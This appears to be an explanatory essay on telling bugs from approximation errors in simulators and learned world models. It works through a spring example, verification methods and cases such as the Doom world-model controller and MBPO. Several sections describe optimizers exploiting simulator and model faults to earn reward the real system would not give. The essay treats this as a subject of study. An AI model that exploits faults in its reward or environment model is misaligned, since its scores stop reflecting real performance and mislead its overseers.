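# Bugs and approximation errors in learned world models

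## Bugs and approximations in hand-written simulators

A world model predicts how an environment changes in response to actions. Engineers have long written such models by hand, usually calling them simulators. A simulator computes how something like an aircraft, a robot arm or a glacier will move, one small time step after another. Researchers can also fit a neural network to recorded data and use it to make the predictions. Both kinds of model often run faster than the real system, so a computer can try far more designs or control rules in the model than anyone could try on hardware, and keep whichever scores best.

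However, the best score may come from a fault in the model. Hand-written simulators have two kinds of faults. A bug is a point where a program departs from its specification, an independent statement of what the program should compute. An approximation error is the difference between a correctly implemented model and the system it describes. The two need different remedies, and the engineering fields that depend on simulation have developed separate procedures for them. A network fitted to data has no obvious specification, so it is unclear whether it can have bugs at all. The difference between bugs and approximation errors is easiest to see in a simulator small enough to write out in full.

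### A simulator of a spring

Take a weight that slides on a spring without friction. Two numbers describe its state: the position q, counted from the rest point, and the velocity v. Let the weight have mass 1 and let the spring constant k, the force per unit of stretch, also be 1. A small motor can push the weight with a force u. Newton's law then gives two equations, dq/dt = v and dv/dt = −kq + u. A computer cannot follow continuous time, so the program advances in steps of length h:

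q_new = q + h·v

v_new = v + h·(−k·q + u)

This method, called explicit Euler, holds the weight's velocity and acceleration fixed for a time step h, uses them to update its position and velocity, and repeats from the new state.

The two lines are the simulator's transition function, which maps a state and an action (here, the push u) to the next state, or to a distribution over next states if the simulator is random. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, such as "push in the direction of motion" or "never push". Applying a policy repeatedly in the simulator produces a sequence of states called a rollout. A reward assigns a number to each step, such as the weight's distance from its rest point, and an optimizer searches for the policy whose rollouts have the highest total reward.

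The specification of this program has two layers, the differential equations with k = 1 and the algorithm for solving them, explicit Euler with step h. Typing k = 0.9 violates both. Even a program that follows the specification exactly has two approximation errors, because Euler steps only approximate the equations, and the equations only approximate a real spring, which loses energy to friction.

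Engineers check for the two faults through verification and validation. Roache (1998), following Boehm and Blottner, describes verification as solving the equations right and validation as solving the right equations. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same division for models that contain neural networks. Code verification means showing that a program correctly implements the intended mathematics, and it should catch the mistyped 0.9. Validation means checking a model against the real system for a stated purpose. For example, a frictionless spring may be good enough for predicting three swings but useless for predicting three hundred. Roy's *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* places solution verification, the estimation of the numerical errors that occur in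 every run, between these two tasks. It comes after code verification because an estimate of numerical error means little while the code still contains mistakes that affect that error.

### Separating the two faults by refinement

Switch the motor off. In the exact equations with k = 1 the energy of the spring, (q² + v²)/2, never changes. In the Euler program it does. Squaring the two update lines and adding them makes the cross terms cancel and leaves

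q_new² + v_new² = (1 + h²)·(q² + v²)

so every step multiplies the energy by 1 + h². Ten time units take 100 steps at h = 0.1, and 1.01 to the power 100 is about 2.70. The spring has nearly tripled its energy with nobody pushing it. At h = 0.01 the same stretch of time takes 1,000 steps, but each adds so little that the total factor is about 1.11.

Smaller time steps do not reduce the error caused by the mistyped constant. A spring with constant k swings with period 2π/√k, so using 0.9 instead of 1 makes the period about 5% too long.

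| Step h | Energy after 10 time units, relative to the start (k = 1) | Error in the period (k = 1) | Error in the period (k mistyped as 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.70 | 0.33% | 5.7% |
| 0.01 | 1.11 | 0.0033% | 5.4% |
| 0.001 | 1.01 | 0.000033% | 5.4% |

Running the same program at ever finer steps and watching the error is the refinement test. In its strict form the error must shrink, and must shrink at the rate that theory predicts for the method. Roy defines the observed order of accuracy from two runs, one coarse and one fine, as

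p = ln(coarse error / fine error) / ln(r)

where r is the ratio of the two step sizes. The energy errors in the table are 1.70, 0.105 and 0.010. The first pair gives p ≈ 1.21 and the second p ≈ 1.02, closing in on 1, which is the order that theory assigns to explicit Euler. The mistyped program's error in the period settles at 5.4%, and its observed order falls to zero.

Computing a simulator's error requires a known solution, which equations complicated enough to need a simulator seldom have. In the method of manufactured solutions, the tester instead picks a solution, substitutes it into the equations, and finds the extra term that would make it exact. For the spring, the tester could pick q = sin 2t. Its acceleration is −4 sin 2t and the spring supplies only −sin 2t, so adding a push of u = −3 sin 2t makes sin 2t the exact solution. The tester feeds that push to the program and checks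 that the output converges to sin 2t at the expected rate. The push does not have to be realistic, because the test concerns only the mathematics. Roy reports this procedure for two fluid-flow codes that used second-order methods, on five grids from 9×9 to 129×129 points. Both had an observed order of about two.

The test can miss coding mistakes that leave the order of accuracy unchanged. Salari and Knupp, in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, write that it identifies any mistake that affects the order of accuracy, and they ran blind trials to show which mistakes it can and cannot expose. In the spring program, for example, suppose the programmer overwrites q before computing v, so that the second line uses the new position instead of the old one. The program then performs a different first-order method instead of explicit Euler, so its error still shrinks in proportion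 to h and it passes the test. The change also improves the simulator, because the new method keeps the energy from drifting. Whether it is a bug depends on which layer of the specification the program is judged against. The National Academies' *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) defines code verification as determining whether a program correctly implements the intended algorithms, and by that standard the change is a mistake. If the program is judged only against the differential equations, the new method is an acceptable way to approximate them.

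A failed test is not conclusive either. Roy notes that the observed order can also fall short because the solution is not smooth, the algorithm itself is defective, or the steps are too coarse for the theory to apply.

The test compares the program with the equations, not with a real spring, so it cannot detect missing friction. If we compared the program's output with measurements of a real spring, the missing friction and the mistyped constant would look alike, because each would leave an error that no refinement removes. We can use refinement to distinguish a coding mistake from a numerical approximation only because someone wrote the equations down independently of the program.

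### What optimizers did with each fault

A small fault in a simulator stays small in ordinary use, because most runs never go near the conditions that make it large. An optimizer can push runs towards those conditions, because it keeps whatever scores well, even when the score comes from the fault. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) is the best collection of cases. It gathers first-hand accounts from researchers in evolutionary computation, a family of methods that repeatedly copy and mutate the best-scoring candidates. The paper presents 32 anecdotes, chosen from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits", so it is good evidence that such exploits happen but no evidence of how often.

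A coding mistake affected Robert Feldt's 1997 work on evolving control software for the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software sets the pressure on two drums attached to it. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the physics simulator. Its force calculation could overflow, which meant that numbers too large for the computer to store rolled over to zero. A controller that applied an enormous force could therefore be scored as if it had put no stress on the aircraft or pilot, which earned a perfect score. This was a bug in the strict sense, because the program returned zero where the intended formula gives a huge number.

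The clearest case of a numerical approximation causing trouble is Karl Sims's work on virtual creatures, bodies made of blocks that evolved to swim in simulated water. His simulator at first used the Euler method, which worked well for typical motion, but integration errors could accumulate when motion was faster. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The spring example shows why faster twitching should add more false energy. If the spring oscillates ω times as fast, its energy is multiplied by 1 + ω²h² at each step, so a vibration ten times as fast gains a hundred times as much false energy per step. A creature of jointed blocks is not a spring, but the "free energy" that Lehman and colleagues describe has the same origin. They call the Euler case a bug, along with a fault in the same simulator's collision code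 that threw creatures into the air when two corners of their own bodies touched. By the definitions used here, only the collision fault is a bug, because the Euler code may have done exactly what Sims wrote it to do.

In later work on soft robots by Nick Cheney and colleagues, the optimizer could influence how coarse the simulator's approximation was. To save computing time, the simulator used a rule of thumb that gave robots with fewer cells a longer time step. Evolution produced robots of only a few cells. With the long step, their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps before the simulator detected a collision, and the simulator then pushed them out with a strong upward force. This force made the robots vibrate, which moved them across the floor.

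### Why the distinction mattered

Feldt's fault can be repaired completely. A programmer can detect the overflow or store the force in a wider format, and either change removes the false zero for every controller. Cheney's team could only reduce their error. They increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum size of a robot and adjusted the time-step rule, all of which make penetration of the ground rarer or less rewarding, but some error remained because the time step was still finite. Similarly, cutting h by a factor of ten in the spring simulation takes ten times the computation and brings the energy factor closer to 1, but still leaves it above 1.

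The two faults also differ in that a proof can rule out bugs but can only bound approximation error. Roy thought a formal proof of correctness for a simulation code "probably not forthcoming". *Verified Numerical Methods for Ordinary Differential Equations* (Kellison and Appel, 2022) gives one for a C program of about twenty lines that simulates the spring described above, without the motor. The program uses the leapfrog method, a second-order alternative to Euler, and takes 1,000 steps of 1/32 time unit. The proof is written in Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, and is built from separate parts. One part shows that the C program carries out exactly the arithmetic operations of a short mathematical description of the algorithm. That part involves no error term and does not depend on whether leapfrog is a good method. The other parts show that, for a spring released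 from position 1, the computed position and momentum at the end of the run are within 0.0308 of the true values. Of that bound, 0.0306 comes from the finite step and about 0.00014 from rounding.

The proof therefore rules out the bug and bounds the approximation error without removing it. The bound holds for one starting state and one run length, which is all Kellison and Appel needed, but an optimizer that can choose its own starting states or run for longer could leave the region the bound covers. Proving the code correct does not by itself limit the size of the error. An explicit Euler program could be proved correct in the same way, and over the same 1,000 steps it would multiply the spring's energy by about 2.65.

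### How a learned world model is made

A learned world model of the spring starts from data, without anyone specifying the spring constant k. An experimenter sets the weight moving, pushes it in various ways and records many transitions, each consisting of a state, a push and the next state. These transitions form the dataset, and the system that produced them, whether a real spring or a simulator, is the training source.

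The model itself is a neural network: a function built from layers of simple arithmetic, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in q, v and u and returns a predicted next position and velocity. A loss function measures how far the predictions lie from the record, most simply as the squared difference averaged over the dataset:

L(w) = average of |f_w(q, v, u) − (q_new, v_new)|²

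Here f_w is the network with weights w. A training program gradually adjusts the weights to reduce L. The later search for a policy is a separate optimization that keeps these weights fixed. Jakeman and colleagues describe the same sequence for scientific models: collect input and output data, fix the network's width and depth, then minimize the mismatch. Their running example is a network that predicts the velocity of the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland from the thickness of the ice and its friction with the ground. The training data came from a conventional simulator that used simplified equations for the ice, so the data included that simulator's approximations.

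After training, the weights are fixed and saved to a file. Another program loads them and evaluates f_w wherever the hand-written simulator would have run its two update lines. Policies, rewards and rollouts work as before, but the spring constant no longer has its own line that a reader can check, as it does in the Euler program.

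## Why a learned model seems to have only fitting errors

Nobody has written an equation that a trained network's weights should match, so the difference between bugs and approximation errors seems to disappear once a network learns the dynamics. The argument for this has four steps:

1. A bug is a departure of a program from its specification.
2. The weights of a trained network have no specification. There is only a dataset and a loss function.
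3. A wrong prediction therefore means either that the network has failed to fit the system that produced its data, or that the data do not represent the real system.
4. Both are fitting errors, so a policy that profits from a wrong prediction exploits a fitting error and never a bug.

The argument covers only the weights, because the programs that train and run them are ordinary software and can have bugs. Its strongest support is that a network can be wrong in many ways without anyone having made a coding mistake.

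### The parts of fitting error

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, divide a learned model's error by comparing four functions. The best possible predictor is f*. The best predictor that the chosen kind of network can represent is f_F. The network that fits the recorded data best is f_n, and the network that the training program actually returns is f_w. Let R(f) be the average loss of f over all the inputs that the training source might produce, recorded or not. Then

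R(f_w) − R(f*) = [R(f_F) − R(f*)] + [R(f_n) − R(f_F)] + [R(f_w) − R(f_n)]

where each term is an average over the random choice of dataset. Bottou and Bousquet call the three brackets approximation error, estimation error and optimization error. "Approximation error" already has a wider meaning here, so the first bracket will go by the name capacity error, and the second by the name sampling error.

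A spring that stiffens as it stretches can show all three. Suppose it pulls back with a force of q + 0.1q³ at position q. To keep the arithmetic short, the learned part of the model predicts only this force, as w·q, with a single weight w. An experimenter measures the force at positions spread evenly between −1 and 1, using a sensor whose random error has a standard deviation of 0.1.

Capacity error arises because no straight line matches a curve. The best choice is w = 1.06, which predicts a pull of 1.06 at position 1, where the true pull is 1.10. The average squared error is about 0.00023, and neither more data nor longer training will lower it.

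Sampling error comes from the noise in a limited number of readings. With 100 readings, the best-fitting w typically differs from 1.06 by a little under 0.02, which adds about 0.0001 to the average squared error. With 10,000 readings, the added error is a hundred times smaller.

Optimization error arises when training stops early. Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts from an initial weight and repeatedly moves it slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. With a start at w = 0 and a step size of 0.01, w reaches only about 0.52 after 100 steps, which adds roughly 0.1 to the average squared error. After 1,000 steps, w reaches about 1.059, and the added error is less than a millionth.

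Reducing one of these errors can increase another. Adding a cubic term to the model would remove the capacity error, but the noise would then disturb two weights instead of one. Bottou and Bousquet also show that stopping early can be the right decision. When computing time is scarcer than data, optimizing less exactly leaves time to process more examples, which may produce a better model. An undertrained network is therefore not evidence that a programmer made a mistake.

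The formula has no term for inputs unlike the training data. R averages over the same distribution that produced the dataset, so positions that the experiment never reaches don't affect it. Suppose a larger network replaces the single weight and matches the true pull almost perfectly between −1 and 1. Many networks use the ReLU function, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, so their output is made of straight pieces. If this network continues beyond position 1 with the slope it had there, it predicts a pull of 3.7 at position 3, where the true pull is 5.7. All three bracketed terms in the formula are close to zero, yet the error of 2 is fifty times the largest error that the one-weight model makes between −1 and 1.

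The data can also be wrong about positions they do cover. For example, Jakeman and colleagues note that a less accurate simulator that needs less compute can supply more training examples but biases the model towards the simulator's errors.

### Why the refinement test fails

The refinement test relies on the error shrinking at a known rate as the steps get finer. Jakeman and colleagues give three reasons why the test rarely works for a neural network.

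One difficulty is that theory seldom supplies the rate at which the error should fall. For a function of d inputs whose slope stays within a fixed limit, *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an average squared error that falls roughly in proportion to n^(−2/(2+d)), where n is the number of training examples. With the spring's three inputs (position, velocity and push), cutting the error tenfold would take about 300 times as much data. With thirty inputs it would take 10¹⁶ times as much. This result assumes that training finds the best-fitting network, which gradient descent may not do. Jiao and colleagues also present guarantees that cover capacity, sampling and optimization error together, but these depend on a special architecture of parallel subnetworks and on constraints on how training may change the weights. The rates are also upper bounds for a whole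 class of functions, so a particular network may do better, whereas a refinement test needs the rate that a correct program should show.

Another obstacle is the lack of a general procedure for refining a network. The Euler program has one setting, h, that brings it closer to the equations. A network has a width, a depth, a dataset and a training time, and no general rule gives the width and depth that suit a larger dataset. Changing only one of them can give a misleading result. In the one-weight example, going from 100 to 10,000 readings lowers the total error from about 0.00033 to 0.00023, and the capacity error keeps it there. The observed order of accuracy is about 0.08, although sampling error alone would give 1. A tester who knew only these figures might wrongly suspect a coding mistake.

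The last obstacle is that training itself often stops the error from falling further. The one-weight model's loss is bowl-shaped, so gradient descent with a small enough step size always moves toward the minimum. A neural network's loss is nonconvex, so it can have several minima, as well as flat regions where progress nearly stops. Training can therefore settle on weights that are not the best available, and more data or a larger network may not help. Correct training code can thus leave the same kind of persistent error that revealed the mistyped spring constant.

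Some models fitted to data avoid these obstacles. Jakeman and colleagues consider convergence tests feasible for some methods with established theory, including certain polynomial models and Gaussian processes, which predict from the similarity between new and recorded inputs. Training can fit a polynomial's coefficients exactly, apart from rounding, so no optimization error obscures the test result.

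For neural networks, they suggest tests with a known answer. The tester picks a model with random weights, uses it to generate artificial data, trains a new model on those data and checks whether it recovers the original weights or predictions. In the spring example, the tester could set w = 0.7, generate the corresponding pulls and see whether training returns 0.7. Repeating the test with different samples and random starting weights shows how much of the error comes from chance. These tests can reveal a mistake in the training code, but not whether weights fitted to real measurements are right, because there are no known correct weights to compare them with.

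### The case for dropping the word "bug"

Some software engineers reach a similar conclusion without using learning theory. Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, compares a function that returns the next calendar date with a model that looks for cancer in a medical image. Calendar rules determine the correct output for every date, so a single wrong date is a bug even if the developers decide not to fix it. No one can write such rules for cancer in images, so developers use machine learning instead. They expect some wrong predictions and do not reject a model because of a single mistake.

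The difference is that trained models lack a rule specifying which output is correct. Kästner stresses that the difference has nothing to do with randomness, since most trained models always return the same output for the same input.

Kästner then suggests that a learned model is more like a specification than a program. In conventional software development, requirements engineers interview users to work out what the system should do, and programmers then implement it. Training resembles the engineers' work because it infers a general rule from particular observations. Turning the fitted model into a running service is usually straightforward, and software can generate most of the code. The remaining task is validation, which means checking whether the model suits its purpose. He therefore recommends avoiding the term "model bug" and speaking of fit or accuracy instead.

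This view works well for the spring. The fitted network replaces the differential equations, which somebody also had to choose and which also left out friction. The way to correct for the missing friction is to measure the real spring under the conditions that matter and change the model. Searching the program for a faulty line would waste time, because the omission isn't a coding mistake. If we treat the network's weights as a description of the spring, it makes sense to correct them the same way.

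Safety standards for road vehicles also distinguish malfunctions from inadequate performance. ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction. ISO 21448 covers hazards from "functional insufficiencies", where nothing has broken but the system's specification or performance is inadequate. An example would be a camera system that works as built but misses a pedestrian in low sunlight. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024 for vehicles that use AI, covers insufficient outputs from AI components alongside systematic errors and random hardware errors. These standards support the idea that a wrong prediction need not be a malfunction. They do not support treating it as less serious, and they allow for other faults in an AI component.

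### Partial specifications

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the weights have no specification. They have no complete one, but neither do most ordinary programs. Kästner writes that comprehensive, formal specifications of software components are rare and that engineers routinely work with vague or incomplete descriptions. In his lecture slides *Model Quality 1*, he adds that software engineers rarely assure correctness and often settle for "good enough". If a program needed a complete specification before it could have bugs, very little software could have bugs.

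An incomplete specification can still rule out some outputs. An engineer can use physics to require that a model of the spring never increase the spring's energy while the motor is off, or that a model of a robot never let one solid object pass through another. Each requirement is independent of the program, as a specification must be. Unlike average accuracy, it is a yes-or-no test of a single prediction, and an engineer can apply it at positions where nobody has recorded any data.

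Such a requirement can expose a bug in a network that fits its data perfectly. Suppose a network is trained on the explicit Euler simulator of the ordinary spring, with k = 1 and h = 0.1, and learns to copy it exactly, so its loss is zero. With the motor off, each predicted step multiplies the energy by 1.01, so the network violates the energy requirement at every state except rest.

A defender of the original argument can correctly reply that this violation is a fitting error, because the Euler data misrepresent the real spring, but it can still be a bug. "Fitting error" describes how a wrong prediction came about, and a prediction with that origin is also a bug if it violates a specification. Similarly, a wrong constant in a hand-written program can be both a typing error and a bug. The fourth step of the argument depends on the two labels excluding each other, which they don't once a partial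 specification exists.

Partial specifications, however, separate bugs from approximation errors differently than the refinement test does. The hand-written Euler program implements the Euler method correctly, but it too increases the spring's energy, so it has a bug under the energy requirement. The soft robots that sank into the ground between time steps would also reveal a bug if the specification required that solid objects never overlap. These approximation errors become violations because the specification now concerns physical behaviour instead of the chosen algorithm. Jakeman and colleagues avoid this shift by treating physical laws and conservation properties as criteria for validation, at least for models meant to explain a system. This keeps verification for questions about the implementation, but it means that an impossible prediction can no longer be called a bug.

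These requirements leave much of the model unchecked. For example, a model that predicts the weight never moves conserves energy exactly but is useless. Writing the energy requirement also takes knowledge of the spring. For the stiffening spring, the energy formula must include the extra pull at large distances, which may be what the engineer wanted the network to learn. The requirement may also need a tolerance because the computer rounds its numbers, and someone has to decide how large a violation is acceptable.

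The violation is harder to repair than the overflow in Feldt's brake simulator, even if both are called bugs. No single weight in the network represents the spring's energy, so further training may correct the prediction for one state and make another worse. Proving that a network meets a requirement at every state, including those no engineer has tried, is a separate problem.

### Data as a specification

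Another reply is that when nobody can write the rules for a task, the data can serve as the specification. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) proposes this for safety-critical systems such as automated vehicles. In its scheme, the test data serve as the requirements specification, which defines what the model must achieve, and the training data form a large part of the design specification, which defines how to achieve it.

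This would change the order in which developers work. At present they usually collect one dataset and split it into training and test sets, so anything missing from the original data is missing from both. Kuwajima and colleagues want developers and their clients to agree first on the conditions in which the system will operate, and then to collect test data to match. In their example, 40% of the test data come from fine days, 30% from fine nights, 20% from rainy days and 10% from rainy nights. Each condition has its own required accuracy. On a fine day the model must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles, and on a fine night 85% of each. The daytime requirement is higher for pedestrians because there are more of them about.

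A model that recognises only 70% of pedestrians on fine days fails to meet a written requirement, so it is reasonable to say it has a bug. The proposal also lets developers check the design for gaps before training begins. If the requirements include rainy nights and the training data contain none, developers can see the gap. Without stated conditions, it might show up only as poor accuracy after the vehicle was on the road.

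Kuwajima and colleagues call the lack of a design specification essential and unavoidable, because engineers cannot choose by hand the values found in training. They also know of no widely accepted process for designing training data. Deciding when test data are complete is also hard. They point to a catalogue of 1,469 hazards for computer vision as one possible measure of coverage, but combining hazards quickly produces more cases than anyone could test. Operating conditions also change over time, so test data that once matched them may stop matching. Some properties, such as resistance to small disturbances of the input, need checks beyond accuracy on the test data.

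The training data are a poor specification if we take them literally. The spring's sensor has a random error of 0.1, so a network that reproduced every reading exactly would typically be wrong by about that much at the recorded positions. The one-weight model, fitted to 100 readings, is more accurate because it departs from them, and is typically wrong by about 0.02. The readings also don't cover the positions between them, and the reason to train a model is to fill those in.

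Test data avoid part of this problem because they set a standard for the model's overall accuracy without specifying each prediction. But a model can then meet the standard and still make large errors. Suppose the spring model must predict 95% of pulls between positions −1 and 1 to within 0.05 of a precise measurement. The large network described earlier passes, and its error of 2 at position 3 doesn't count because the requirement doesn't cover that position. Even between −1 and 1, one prediction in twenty can be wrong by any amount. A policy can find one of those predictions and return to it at every step, exploiting an error that the requirement allows.

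## How policies exploit errors in learned dynamics

Optimizers exploit errors in learned models the same way they exploit faults in hand-written simulators, by keeping whatever scores well. Researchers call it model exploitation when a policy scores well in a model because the model is wrong, and does worse in the real environment. Experiments on games and robots have produced clear cases, but some researchers who looked for exploitation in other systems found little. How much exploitation occurs seems to depend largely on how far the rollouts stray from the recorded data.

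### From a small fitting error to a bad policy

In the stiffening spring example, the large network matches the spring's true pull, q + 0.1q³, almost perfectly between −1 and 1. Beyond the recorded positions, its prediction continues in a straight line, so it underestimates the pull. The policy applies one constant push of at most 10. Its reward is the position where the push balances the spring's pull, minus half the push as a penalty for the motor's power use.

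| Steady push | Position in the model | Position on the real spring | Predicted reward | Real reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2.43 | 2.02 | 1.82 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 2.80 | 1.50 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 7.85 | 3.93 | 2.85 | −1.07 |

The best push on the real spring is about 2.43. The optimizer maximizes only the predicted reward, which keeps rising past position 1 because each further unit of distance adds 1 and the power needed subtracts only 0.65. It therefore chooses the strongest push available. On the real spring, that policy gets a reward of −1.07, worse than leaving the motor off. The model's error did not show up in the loss because no reading came from beyond position 1.

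An error in the other direction would have done much less harm. If the network modeled the spring as far too stiff beyond position 1, the optimizer would stop there and earn a real reward of 0.45, only 0.16 below the best possible. The search favors actions whose reward the model overestimates and avoids those whose reward it underestimates, so the selected policy's score can be inflated even if the model's errors average out to zero.

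This selection effect can occur even when the policy stays within the recorded data. Suppose 100 policies would each earn 1, and the model's predictions for them have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest prediction will typically be about 1.25, or about 1.39 with 10,000 such policies. Searching over more policies therefore produces a larger overestimate from the same model.

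In practice an optimizer usually changes the policy gradually, and each change can take the rollouts further from the data. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained a model on data from one policy, kept improving the policy without retraining the model, and recorded the model's loss on the states that each later policy visited. The loss rose as the policies diverged from the original one, but more slowly when the model had more training data. Extra data from the old policy therefore also improved predictions for similar new policies.

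Rollouts add to the problem because each predicted state becomes the model's next input. A small error at one step makes the next input slightly wrong. After enough steps, the input may resemble nothing in the dataset, even if the policy has barely changed.

### The Doom experiment

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an early case in detail. The task comes from VizDoom, a research version of the video game Doom. Monsters at the far end of a room shoot fireballs, and the player moves left or right to avoid them. The reward is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The task counts as solved if the average reward over 100 runs is above 750.

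Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 rollouts in which the player moved at random. They used the images to train an autoencoder, a network that compressed each frame into 64 numbers and approximately reconstructed the frame from them. A second network, which had a memory, then learned to predict the next 64 numbers from the current ones and the player's action. It predicted a probability distribution instead of a single outcome, and also estimated the probability that the player would die. Running this network repeatedly simulated the game without images or the Doom engine.

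The controller had 1,088 parameters, while the model's two networks had about 6.1 million between them. It computed a weighted sum of 1,088 inputs, made up of the 64 numbers for the current frame and 1,024 from the second network's memory. An evolutionary search adjusted the weights to maximize survival time in the substitute game, scoring each generation's 64 candidates on 16 runs each. The controller never played Doom itself during training.

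In early experiments, the search found controllers whose movements kept the monsters from ever firing in some rollouts. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a particular way, though Doom has no such rule. Because the reward counted only survival, a controller could score as well by exploiting a model error that removed fireballs as by dodging them.

Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why the controller could exploit the model. The controller reached states unlike those in the random recordings, and the model's predictions for these new states were poor. The controller also received the contents of the model's memory, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state. The memory helps determine what the model will predict next, so the controller could react to signs of a coming fireball that were invisible to a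 player, and choose movements that changed the prediction. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest that this weakness may be why many earlier projects learned a model of an environment but did not fully replace the environment with it.

Adding randomness made exploitation harder. At each step, the program adjusts the network's predicted distribution using a setting called the temperature, then samples one outcome from it. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, lower values favour the most likely outcomes, and higher values make unlikely outcomes more common. The table gives the average number of steps survived by controllers trained at each temperature, with the standard deviation across runs.

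| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the controller was almost perfect in the model and no better than random play in the game. The monsters in the model failed to fire whatever the controller did, so its success there did not come from a trick it had discovered for this setting. A low temperature can cause this. A common way to apply a temperature is to raise each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. At 0.10, this would reduce a monster's 10% chance of firing at some step to about three in ten billion.

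The low-temperature failure came from a sampling setting as well as from the weights. At a temperature of 1.15, the same kind of model, trained on the same recordings, produced a controller that solved the task. The low-temperature model gave fireballs some probability, but the program almost never sampled them. Ha and Schmidhuber chose the low setting deliberately, so it was not a bug. If a programmer had accidentally typed 0.10 instead of 1.00, a bug would have caused the same failure, and anyone who looked only at the rollouts could have mistaken it for a fitting error.

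At a temperature of 1.00, where the program samples from the distribution that the network learned, the controller still averaged 277 more steps in the model than in the game. Part of this gap may come from the program's rule for deciding when the player died, rather than from the network's weights. The program declared the player dead only when the predicted probability of death exceeded 50%, because Ha and Schmidhuber found this more stable than a random draw. Under that rule, a controller that kept the predicted risk at 49% on every step would never die in the model.

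At a temperature of 1.15, the controller instead did better in the game than in the model. The model's fireballs had become less predictable than those in the game, which made them harder to survive. At 1.30, the extra randomness began to hinder learning. Ha and Schmidhuber describe the temperature as trading off realism against exploitability. Only scores from the game could show that 1.15 was the best setting, so tuning the temperature still required the environment that the model was meant to replace.

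### Short rollouts from real states

The Doom controller trained on rollouts of up to 2,100 steps in a model fitted once to random play. Janner and colleagues changed both conditions in an algorithm called model-based policy optimization, or MBPO. It keeps collecting real data and uses the model only for short stretches. Its main loop has four steps:

1. Train the model on all the real transitions collected so far.
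2. Run the current policy in the real environment and add the new transitions to the dataset.
3. Pick many states at random from the real dataset. From each one, run the policy in the model for k steps and store the synthetic transitions.
4. Update the policy on the synthetic transitions.

The program repeats the last three steps many times before it retrains the model. For each step in the real environment, it makes 20 to 40 updates to the policy, more than most model-free methods can make without becoming unstable. The model never has to predict 1,000 steps ahead, even when a task lasts that long, because every synthetic rollout branches from a state that really occurred.

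The model is an ensemble, a group of networks trained on different random resamples of the same data. Each network predicts an average and a spread for the next state and the reward, and the program picks one network at random for each step. The networks tend to disagree where data are scarce, so a policy gains less from a mistake that only one of them makes. But they can still share a mistake. For example, if every network had learned the stiffening spring from readings at positions between −1 and 1, all of them might predict too weak a pull at position 3.

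A model error reaches the policy through the critic, a network that estimates the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. For a synthetic transition, the critic's estimate moves towards

predicted reward + γ · (estimated value at the predicted next state)

where γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The actor, which is the policy itself, then shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly. Both terms can contain a model error: the predicted reward may be too high, or the predicted next state may be one that the action cannot really reach.

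Short rollouts limit how far predicted states can drift from the data, but an inflated value can still spread to distant states. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that some action leads from state A to a very valuable state. The critic raises its estimate for A, then for states that lead to A, so an error in a single predicted step can affect the policy many steps earlier. Real data is the best protection in this loop, because if the policy tries that action in A and doesn't reach the predicted state, the transition enters the dataset before the model next trains.

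Janner and colleagues tested MBPO on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a hand-written physics simulator that served as the real environment. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as its underlying model-free algorithm did after 3 million. They also varied rollout length on Hopper, a one-legged robot. The best schedule began at one step and rose to 15. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit, 200-step rollouts did worse, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning.

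Janner and colleagues then tested for exploitation directly by comparing the rewards that a trained Hopper policy collected in the model and in the simulator. The two were highly correlated. The model tended to underestimate the real reward, both on Hopper and on their other tasks, whereas exploitation would make it overestimate. They conclude that a policy may not exploit the model at all if the rollouts are short enough.

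Their result is good evidence that exploitation is avoidable, but the underestimates may partly result from long rollouts breaking down. When they replayed a 450-step sequence of hops in the model 1,000 times, the regular hopping motion gradually deteriorated. A robot that stumbles collects less reward, so accumulated errors can lower the predicted total even if the policy has exploited smaller errors along the way. The tests also cover tasks on which MBPO learned well. It later failed on tasks from another collection, the DeepMind Control Suite, for reasons covered in the discussion of coding mistakes.

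### Learning from imagined latent states

Dreamer, a family of agents developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, combines the actor and critic with the compressed states that Ha and Schmidhuber used. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) describes the original version's full loop. An encoder turns each image and the preceding history into a latent state, a list of numbers that summarizes the situation. A transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, and a reward model predicts the reward. Another network reconstructs the image from the latent state, but only to help train the others.

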